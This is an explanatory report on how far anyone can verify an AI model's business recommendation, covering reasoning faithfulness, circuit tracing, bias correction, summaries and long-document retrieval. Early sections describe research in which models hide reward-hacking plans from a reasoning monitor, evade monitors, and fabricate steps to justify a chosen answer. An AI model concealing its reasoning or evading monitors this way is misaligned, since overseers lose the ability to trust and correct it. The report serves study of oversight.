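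When researchers plant a hint that changes a model's answer, they know a cause of that answer, which they don't in most tests. An explanation that omits the hint is therefore incomplete. But the test reveals little about how models report ordinary factors such as growth or debt, which they may be more likely to mention. It also stops working when models ignore the hints, which makes them more reliable in that respect but doesn't necessarily make their explanations more faithful. Mayne and colleagues argue that this is happening as models improve, and note that Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it had no good dedicated test of whether its models' reasoning was faithful.

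Training can also make reasoning less candid, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model that sometimes got credit for tasks without doing them properly, and penalised it when its reasoning revealed a plan to do so. After enough of this training, the model still did this but no longer wrote about it in its reasoning.

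If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it can either stop taking them or stop writing about them. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning. If a developer penalised a business adviser model for mentioning a brochure's tone, the model might learn to leave the brochure out of its reasoning while still being influenced by it.

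*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways reasoning could become less informative. Developers may accidentally let the reasoning affect a model's grades in training, or build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Training that rewards only the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. The paper adds another cause, which is that the training rewards may not match what the developers want.

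Current models still usually write reasoning that people can follow. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary by thezvi, describes this Google model's reasoning as readable by default. When Argon has an incentive to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, it often can, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This suggests that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model probably needs some written steps to do a long valuation, but it may not need them to form a general impression that a firm is well run.

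The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability grows as the first stage of training improves. A more capable model may therefore leave a less complete record of how it reached a recommendation.

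The board may not receive the model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports, from suppliers' documentation checked in May 2026, that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original text. Anthropic offered full and summarised versions for some models, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. Google displayed its models' reasoning in one of its developer tools. A summary is another generated text, and it can omit a doubt about the largest customer's contract that the original reasoning discussed at length.

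## Can the reason be found by looking inside the network?

A model's written reasons may leave out something that influenced its recommendation, but anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record every number in the calculation that produced the recommendation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to turn those numbers into a description of how a network reaches its outputs. Researchers have partly succeeded with short prompts, but nobody has published such a description for anything like the contents of a data room.

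*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes the information a model represents from how its components combine that information to produce behaviour. A useful trace has to cover both. For the sensor firm, an engineer would need to find out whether the model represented the fact that the firm's largest customer can leave, and then whether this affected the recommendation to buy.

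### One trace from start to finish

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed procedure in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial LLM from 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku had worked out the state first or had memorised the answer.

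Besides attention, each layer of an LLM has a block of units that processes the numbers at each token separately. The researchers first recorded the numbers *x* that entered each block and the numbers *y* that came out as the model processed a large amount of text.

Next, they broke this activity into features. A feature should stand for one thing, such as Texas, whereas superposition can make a single unit respond to many things. To find features, the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to predict *y* from *x*. In simplified form:

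a = J(W_in x)

ŷ = W_out a

Here *a* lists the activity of every feature, and *J* sets any activity below a threshold to zero. Training chooses the weights that minimise

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖wᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which *wᵢ* is what feature *i* contributes to the output. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, has the same kind of objective but reconstructs its own input, so *y* equals *x*. It can find concepts in a layer, while a transcoder also imitates what the block does with them. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

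The third step was to link the features. The researchers put the transcoder in place of Haiku's blocks, which gave them a replacement model. Because the copy is imperfect, they added the missing amounts back for each prompt as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also kept the attention shares at their values from the original run. With these in place, the direct influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is a simple product of its activity and a connecting weight:

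A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

The influences on *t* add up. Suppose that, for the sensor firm, a "fast growth" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4 on a "recommend buying" feature, while "customer may leave" has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.3. Their influences are 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 2 × −0.3 = −0.6, which total 0.6. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these links, from the words of the prompt to one output token. It resembles a scorecard with many stages, but applies to only one prompt.

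Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then read samples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group similar features by hand. The Dallas graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

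The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by changing features inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

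### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a small research LLM's replacement model, without error nodes, on words that the LLM predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model chose the same word half the time. Its normalised reconstruction error, which would be zero for a perfect copy, was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku's replacement model.

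The researchers also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of switching off a feature on other features. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors built up over many layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for the whole route from a clause in a contract to "buy". The experiments were also coarse, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often to the negative of their normal values, and chose the layers where this had the largest effect. Such a test can show that a group of features matters, but not how much it matters at its normal strength.

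Despite these gaps, the graphs sometimes show what a reader of the output would miss. In one case, Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, but the written reasoning looked like a normal calculation. A model advising a business could do the same with the seller's asking price, choosing a growth forecast that makes the price look fair. An analyst who suspected this could also change the asking price and see whether the forecast moved.

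### Where a graph can miss the main step

Haiku also correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to text following "(b)", but didn't show how Haiku had picked 1945 over the other years, because that choice depended on attention and the method takes the attention shares as given. The researchers found three features by hand that seemed to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

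This gap matters for decision models such as those Duan and colleagues built, which choose among the labels of valid options. A graph for one of these models might show that it chose the label attached to "buy" but leave out the comparison that made "buy" the better option.

A graph also omits inactive features, even though these can be important. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it invents an answer, researchers may have to explain why those features were inactive. If the clause in the customer's contract failed to activate any feature for a serious risk, the graph for "buy" would not show this. Ameisen and colleagues look for such features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin. An analyst could compare the real contract with a version that states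 the danger bluntly, but would first have to know that the clause was there.

The method fails almost entirely on some text. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

Feature labels can also be wrong. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, so the researchers could check exactly when each feature was active. They found that some of the labels they had chosen by reading samples of text were mistaken. One feature they thought represented sums ending in 5 actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every contract in which a "customer may leave" feature should be active, so a mistake in that label would be harder to find.

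### A hiring decision with a hidden factor

A simpler method is enough when researchers already suspect a particular factor. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked LLMs which job candidates a company should interview. They used real résumés and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or White, or male or female. Every model received one of four instructions not to discriminate.

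These instructions worked with simple prompts. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. Where bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, both in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet and in four open models.

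The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and even in these cases the reasoning contained only neutral grounds. This result is more relevant to companies than experiments with planted hints, because names and colleges are ordinary parts of a résumé.

The researchers then corrected the four open models from the inside. For each layer, they computed the average activity for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result to get a direction *u*. They also computed the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity *v* to the midpoint:

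v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction. If one group averages 6 and the other 2, the midpoint is 4, and the formula moves every résumé to 4 along that direction while leaving the rest of its activity unchanged. The researchers applied this correction for race and gender at every token in every layer.

The correction usually reduced the bias to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the correction also worked on very different texts.

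Karvonen and Marks detected the bias by changing names and comparing decisions, without looking inside the models. In a further experiment, they removed the names and listed an affiliation with either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so a change in the decision didn't prove that race was responsible. Looking inside the models added evidence: correcting for race there reduced the difference, which suggests that the models had been using the college as a sign of race. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the direction used for the correction may also carry other information that differed between the groups.

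The pump manufacturer's analyst could test the tone of the sensor firm's brochure in the same way. The analyst would run an open model on confident and neutral versions of many brochures, find the direction that separates them, and move the sensor firm's brochure to the midpoint. If the recommendation changed to "do not buy", tone would probably be a necessary factor. Rewriting the brochure is an easier test, but it may also change the brochure's facts. Both tests require someone to suspect the tone first. Attribution graphs could in principle reveal unsuspected factors, but they gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of prompts.

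### Several correct accounts of one network

Even a perfect internal trace may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the same rule as the two-input network described earlier. Their network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output.

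Researchers found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways its units' activity could be read as logical steps, such as "and" and "or". There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. Different parts of a network can each be enough to produce its behaviour, just as high growth and a low price are each enough under the one-line rule.

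Méloux and colleagues also started from two possible algorithms and searched the network for places where internal changes had exactly the effects that each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. An experiment like swapping Texas for California can therefore confirm one account without ruling out another.

This makes looking inside the network less promising. An engineer can read the code of the two earlier programs and see that they apply the one-line rule in different orders. In a trained network, both descriptions might pass every test that researchers now use.

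Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs are very different from their tiny networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, and an LLM learns a vast number of tasks. Nobody knows whether training on so many tasks is enough to leave a single explanation.

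A board may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. If two explanations both predict that a higher price would change "buy" to "do not buy", the board can use either. If they make different predictions about another firm, an analyst can run the model on that firm and discard the explanation whose prediction was wrong. This doesn't solve the problem for a director who wants to know what happened inside the model, because explanations that make all the same predictions may still differ on that.

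### Long documents and closed models

Reading a graph takes skilled work. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method succeeds, a trained person can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, before any further experiments. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

The data room has about two million words. At one or more tokens per word and Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, there would be at least about 470 million active features to link before any pruning. Each graph also explains only one output token. If the model writes several pages before "buy", the graph may lead back to a sentence in the model's own reasoning, which the analyst would need more graphs to explain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on sparse autoencoders that average over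 a whole turn of a conversation. This might make long texts more manageable, though Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

A company also needs access to the model's internal numbers. Customers of Jev don't have this access, and neither do those who use Claude or GPT models through the developers' servers. They can edit the documents and rerun the model, but they can't record or change its features. Tracing an open model instead wouldn't solve the problem, because two models can recommend "buy" for different reasons.

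If the advice came from an open model, the company could do the tracing itself. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. But each model needs its own transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to many layers, and they warn that training these can be expensive. Tracing a model as large as Kimi K3 would be a research project rather than a routine check before a board meeting.

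With a closed model, the board would have to ask the developer for a trace. A contract could require the developer to keep the exact version of the model and examine it on request. The board would still depend on the developer's choice of what to look for, and could not repeat the analysis.

### Where the field stands

Two leading research teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering models to solving specific problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable parts but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

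One reason to look inside the network is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model does something it shouldn't have, Anthropic's team also tries to find out which parts of the context led to its decision. The board has a similar question about "buy", but Anthropic's researchers are studying their own company's models and have full access to them.

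The change of direction also followed some disappointments. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 survey for general readers, reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model's features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no clear connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

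A more hopeful result came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a unit) have one main job. On this view, the mixed units in earlier networks were mostly due to ordinary, fixable problems rather than superposition. If that holds up, engineers may be able to read many units without first training a transcoder.

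According to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, some people at OpenAI called the result a historic advance, while many interpretability researchers thought it was good but more modest work. thezvi considers it important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* also welcomes the result but describes the field as "very far from being solved". Even if every unit had a clear label, someone would still have to work out how millions of them combined to produce one recommendation.

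### What a trace of "buy" could establish today

Suppose the pump manufacturer used an open model for which transcoders already exist. An engineer could reduce the case to one paragraph that gives the sensor firm's growth, its price and the clause in its largest customer's contract, and ask for a one-word answer. If this were one of the prompts on which the method works, the graph might contain "customer may leave" features with a negative influence on "buy". If suppressing those features raised the probability of "buy" from 0.83 to 0.95, that would be good evidence that the clause had counted against the purchase but other factors had outweighed it.

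Deleting the clause from the paragraph might produce the same rise with far less work. The internal trace could also show how the clause had its effect, for example whether it activated features for lost sales or only features for legal paperwork. That would help a director judge whether the model had understood the danger.

The trace could not rule out other influences. Lindsey and colleagues warn that in a safety audit their method would quite possibly miss the important part of the computation, so a graph without a "confident brochure" feature would be weak evidence that tone had no influence. A trace of the short paragraph also would not explain the original recommendation. The clause is one of three facts in the paragraph but only a few lines among 400 contracts in the data room, and the model may have treated it quite differently there.

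## How can anyone tell whether the model considered all the relevant inputs?

The pump manufacturer's board also wanted to know whether the model had missed anything that mattered, such as the clause that lets the sensor firm's largest customer leave. Tracing methods mostly test factors that somebody already has in mind, so they are poor at finding omissions. The clause could have dropped out of the advice in four ways:

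- Nobody supplied it, because the seller left the customer's contract out of the data room.
- The seller supplied it, but it never reached the model. The software cut off the end of a long file, a search step didn't retrieve the contract, or a summary omitted the clause.
- It reached the model but had no influence on the recommendation.
- It influenced the recommendation, but with the wrong weight. The model treated the possible loss of 38% of sales as a minor legal point.

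Each failure needs a different remedy. Only the seller can provide a missing contract, while an engineer can repair a search step. If the clause reached the model but didn't affect its recommendation, the company needs different instructions or a different model. An analyst can look for missing and lost documents without studying the model, by comparing the files the company needs with the files it received and with the exact text that reached the model. Finding out how the model used that text takes experiments.

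### Why zero influence does not prove neglect

Suppose the analyst deletes the papers from the settled lawsuit, runs the model again several times, and gets the same probability of "buy". The model may have overlooked the papers. It may also have considered them and rightly given them no weight, because the settlement was final and the sensor firm had already paid. Or the accounts may also describe the settlement, so deleting the papers removed no information (the overdetermination discussed earlier).

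A better test is to edit the papers, and every other mention of the lawsuit, so that the claim is still open and larger than the firm's annual profit. If the advice still doesn't change, the model is probably neglecting the lawsuit. If it does change, the model can use such information, and the original result was more likely a sound judgement than an oversight.

### Missing facts that the model fills in

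A careful human adviser who noticed that the largest customer's contract was missing would ask for it. LLMs often answer anyway. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits. In 56% of them, they withheld facts needed to decide the case. They gave four AI systems the relevant law and official guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified only 8% of the incomplete cases as impossible to decide, Gemini 3 identified 15% and GPT-5.2 identified 30%. Yet all four got between 84% and 90% of the complete cases right, so a model's accuracy on complete cases is a poor guide to how it handles incomplete ones.

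Detailed instructions to hold back when facts were missing helped, but at a cost. GPT-5.2 then recognised 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68% because it held back too often. Afane and colleagues got better results by dividing the work among three agents. One extracts a checklist *R* of requirements from the official guidance, another compares each requirement with the facts *F*, and a third reviews the comparison. The gaps are

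G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}

The system decides only if it finds no critical gap. Running on Sonnet 4.5, it got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right.

Sometimes a simple instruction is enough to prevent most unsupported claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested models on questions that their reference material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the rate fell from 90% to 6%.

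Newer models are better at looking up available facts. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked models how much an investor in India would receive from selling a fund, which depends on the investor's tax residence. When the researchers removed this fact from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were based on Indian residence in all 20 runs and never mentioned that this was an assumption. The researchers had chosen that model because it failed in earlier trials. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the facts they needed without a reminder and answered correctly in all 20 runs. But the facts were available in those runs, so the result doesn't show what these models do when nobody has supplied them.

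Such assumptions are hard to catch afterwards. If the model assumes that the missing contract has ordinary terms, every figure in its memo may still match the documents, so a director who checks the memo against the data room may find no error.

### What summaries leave out

Even models with a million-token limit cannot take in the whole data room at once. Some decision models accept far less. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), one rejected 72 of 243 test items as too long. The user can at least see a rejection, whereas software that searches the documents for relevant passages, or summarises them first, can lose a fact without warning.

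*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often a summary changes an investment decision. The source documents were 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls, all from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. GPT-5.4-mini compressed each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read either the source or the summary. From the text alone, they estimated the probabilities that the company's shares would return less than −5% over the next quarter ("bear"), more than 5% ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). Averaging three runs gave *p*ₛ for the source and *p*_c for the compressed version.

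The decision flips if the most probable outcome changes. Lee and colleagues also measured smaller movements with the total variation distance:

d = ½ Σᵥ |p_c(v) − pₛ(v)|

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *v*. If a summary changed the recommendation on the sensor firm from "buy: 0.83" to "buy: 0.55", the distance would be 0.28, even though the advice would still be to buy.

To measure chance variation, the researchers had the models reread the originals. Rereading flipped the decision for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls, compared with 31.5% and 24.9% for summarising. The average distance for filings was 0.050 with rereading and 0.153 with summarising.

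The summaries could have this effect even if they were accurate. Lee and colleagues used an LLM to split each document into single facts and sort them into headline results, context that qualifies those results, and boilerplate. Qualifying facts made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. A summary of the sensor firm could mention the 14% growth and omit the customer who may leave.

To test whether the missing context was responsible, the researchers added omitted facts back to summaries that had flipped the decision. For filings, restoring qualifying facts recovered the original decision in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts recovered it in 16% to 19%. For calls, where the summaries had kept most of the context, qualifying facts recovered it in 33% of cases and the other facts in 19% to 27%. Lost qualifications therefore explain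 some of the flips, but most decisions stayed flipped after the qualifying facts were restored.

Summaries of the same document by two different models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time, and some models' summaries tended to make companies look better or worse than the original documents did. Summaries of twice the length, at 40 bullets, still changed decisions far more often than rereading the original did.

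The proposed remedy begins with better instructions, which tell the model to keep the comparisons and caveats that give each fact its meaning. These instructions alone reduced flips to 21.2% for filings and 22.1% for calls. In the full procedure, two models each write a summary this way. An agent then checks the original on the points where the summaries disagree and picks the one that overstates less. Flips fell to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls, but the improvement over better instructions alone was not statistically significant.

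In one earnings call, the defence company Lockheed Martin discussed Golden Dome, a new business opportunity. One summary of the call presented it as a main source of new growth. The other noted that management couldn't yet put a figure on it and couldn't rule out further problems with some older programmes. The agent picked the second summary, which led to "neutral", as the original call did. The first summary led to "bull".

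Even with the full procedure, the model made a different decision from the summary than from the original for nearly one filing in five. The different decisions were not necessarily worse, because Lee and colleagues didn't ask human analysts to judge them. They also tested the summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Its forecasts were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the original documents, but more accurate with summaries from the full procedure. Ordinary summaries therefore seem to lose information that matters to investors.

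### Finding a fact in a long text

If a summary is risky, the company could give the model whole documents, or a search program could select the relevant pages. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, offers a way to compare these options. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full text, with retrieved passages, and with only the passages that contain the answer. For any condition *c*, the share of the available benefit that the model recovers is

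(S_c − S_none) / (S_evidence − S_none)

where each *S* is a score. Subtracting *S*_none removes what the model could answer from general knowledge. Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On artificial tasks, they made less use of evidence inside a long text than of the same evidence alone. On questions that combined several passages, full texts worked better than retrieved ones, because retrieval sometimes missed a passage.

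*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models under the same four conditions. People wrote the questions about charts, tables and complicated layouts in real documents such as financial reports. The last column applies Xia's formula to the whole-document scores.

| Model | No document | Relevant pages only | Three retrieved pages | Whole document | Benefit recovered from whole document |
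|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% | 96% |

The newest models lose little accuracy when they have to find the evidence themselves, and they do better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages. The table probably understates the loss on long documents, because a third of the full data set consists of chart questions, which use single pages. The best models got about 18% of questions wrong when given only the right pages, so they misread evidence more often than they failed to find it.

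*XL-DocBench* (2026) reports that retrieval helps when it returns a small amount of relevant text, but can hurt when it misses a necessary page. A search for "risks to revenue" might well miss a clause headed "Assignment and change of control".

### Position, length and competing content

Many models make less use of information in the middle of a long text than of information near the beginning or end. Duan and colleagues found this pattern in Jev, the single-pass decision model, and in two LLMs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. When the evidence was near the middle, Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. On another set of tasks, its accuracy was 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for texts of around 20,000 tokens.

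Yang and colleagues found that Jev could retrieve one user's access code from any position in texts of up to 20,000 tokens without error. It often failed when it had to combine several entries about one user, such as the dates on which the user joined and left projects. With 16 such entries among other users' records, it answered 61% of questions correctly. When the researchers deleted the other users' records, it answered all of them correctly. To rule out length as the cause, they put the user's entries together at the end of the log and replaced the other records with essays of the same length. Accuracy rose from 64% to 99%, which indicates that the errors came mainly from the similar records rather than the length of the text.

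*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that attention explains this. Attention shares add up to 1, so other text that matches well takes some of the evidence's share. Under the formula given earlier, if the evidence has a match score of 10 and 1,000 other tokens score 0, the evidence gets 96%. Adding another 1,000 tokens that score 0 lowers this only to 92%, but instead adding one token that scores 10 lowers it to 49%.

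Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long texts and asked small open models for the code. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got at least 96% right in neutral text of up to 32,000 tokens, but only 11% to 21% when the surrounding sentences had the same form as the hidden one. Across five models, the attention on the hidden sentence predicted errors far better than the length of the text did. But most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. Nothing in the text showed which code was right, so a person would also have had to guess. In shorter texts without such a contradiction, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

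The largest model in this retrieval experiment had 3 billion parameters, and the effect is much smaller in bigger models reading real documents. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 on 270 facts. They surrounded each source document with either documents on the same topic or random ones of similar length. GPT-5-mini got 76.3% right with the source alone, 74.8% with four random documents added, and 70.7% with four on the same topic. Grok 4.3 showed a similar gap with four extra documents but not with two. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four documents on the same topic than with four random ones.

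Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found much larger drops in accuracy when they moved a maths problem from the end of a text to the middle. When the surrounding text contained other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% at 64,000 tokens, while three of four newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) stayed within six percentage points. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points. Some of this loss may be confusion about which problem to solve, since the task itself moved. A board's question about the sensor firm, by contrast, would be separate from the documents.

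These experiments suggest that near-duplicate documents in a long data room are a greater danger than its length. The sensor firm may have 30 customer contracts with almost the same wording, and an amendment may have replaced the clause that the model reads. The strongest models handle this better than earlier ones, but they still make such mistakes. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a test on long professional documents in which the best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, met every requirement on only 30.7% of tasks. Common failures included ignoring footnotes and exclusions and relying on outdated evidence. The test keeps only tasks that at least two leading models had failed, so the success rate for ordinary documents should be higher.

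The clause matters because of the 38% of sales shown in a different document, the accounts. Models are less accurate with such combinations than with single facts. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs, mostly from 2025, on US company filings. Accuracy fell by 18.6% when a question required following one company over several years, and by 14.35% when it required comparing companies.

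A model can also retrieve a fact and then not use it. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's foreign residence in all 15 runs of one test, but in 14 of them repeated a figure that a calculation tool had worked out for a resident. So a log showing that the model opened the customer's contract would not prove that the contract affected the advice.

### Influence with the wrong weight

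A fact can measurably influence a model's recommendation and still receive far too much or too little weight. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), an irrelevant dice roll changed Jev's estimate of a criminal sentence, although the facts of the case stayed the same. An attribution method could correctly measure the roll's influence, but a person would need to know about sentencing to say that it should have had none.

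A model can also give a summary too much weight when it has the original text as well. Yang and colleagues gave Jev a log and a summary that left out the latest entry. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, even though the log contradicted it. Its stated confidence barely helped to identify these errors. If the seller's brochure describes the largest customer as committed for five years, a model like Jev might follow the brochure even if the contract contradicts it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open LLM, detected 95% of the outdated summaries in shorter logs when it wrote out its reasoning first.

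The right weight for an input is often a matter of opinion. One experienced buyer might reject the sensor firm because of the clause, while another might ask for a lower price or a new agreement with the customer. An analyst who wants to test how the model weighted the clause has to decide beforehand which responses would be reasonable.

### Planting facts to see whether the model notices

The company can estimate how often the model misses important facts by planting some in test data rooms. Suppose it collects 60 old data rooms for which the model recommends "buy". A lawyer and an accountant write 60 facts, each serious enough to change a sensible buyer's mind, and plant one in each data room. One data room gets a change-of-control clause, another a pension deficit in a footnote, and another an amendment that cancels a patent licence. The lawyer and accountant vary where each fact appears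 and how many similar documents surround it. Before running the model again, they write down how each fact should change its advice.

Testers should put each of the 60 facts in a separate file. If one file held them all, a single fact could change the advice, and the test would not show whether the model had considered the others. Testers should also run each file several times with the fact and several times without it, because the advice can vary by chance. Some additional files should contain harmless facts, such as a small claim that the firm has already settled. Otherwise a model that rejected every firm with an unusual document would get a perfect score.

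Suppose the model passes all 60 tests. If it misses each fact with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Even if the model misses nothing in the 60 tests, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%. At that rate, a model reading a data room with 20 such facts would miss at least one about 63% of the time. One miss in the 60 tests would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to 7.7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 tests without a miss.

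When the model misses a fact, Xia's comparison helps locate the failure. The analyst gives the model only the clause and a one-page description of the firm. If the model now advises against buying, it can recognize the danger, and the clause was lost in the search, the summary or the long text. If it still recommends buying, it probably gives the clause too little weight.

The 5% limit applies only to the kinds of fact that the lawyer and accountant thought to plant. It would hold more generally only if the 60 facts were a random sample of all the facts that matter, but nobody has a complete list to sample from. If neither the lawyer nor the accountant thought of export controls, the test provides no evidence about whether the model would notice them. Planted facts may also be easier to notice than real ones, because a clause written for a test tends to be clearer than one that a seller's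 lawyers negotiated.

### Why the model alone cannot prove completeness

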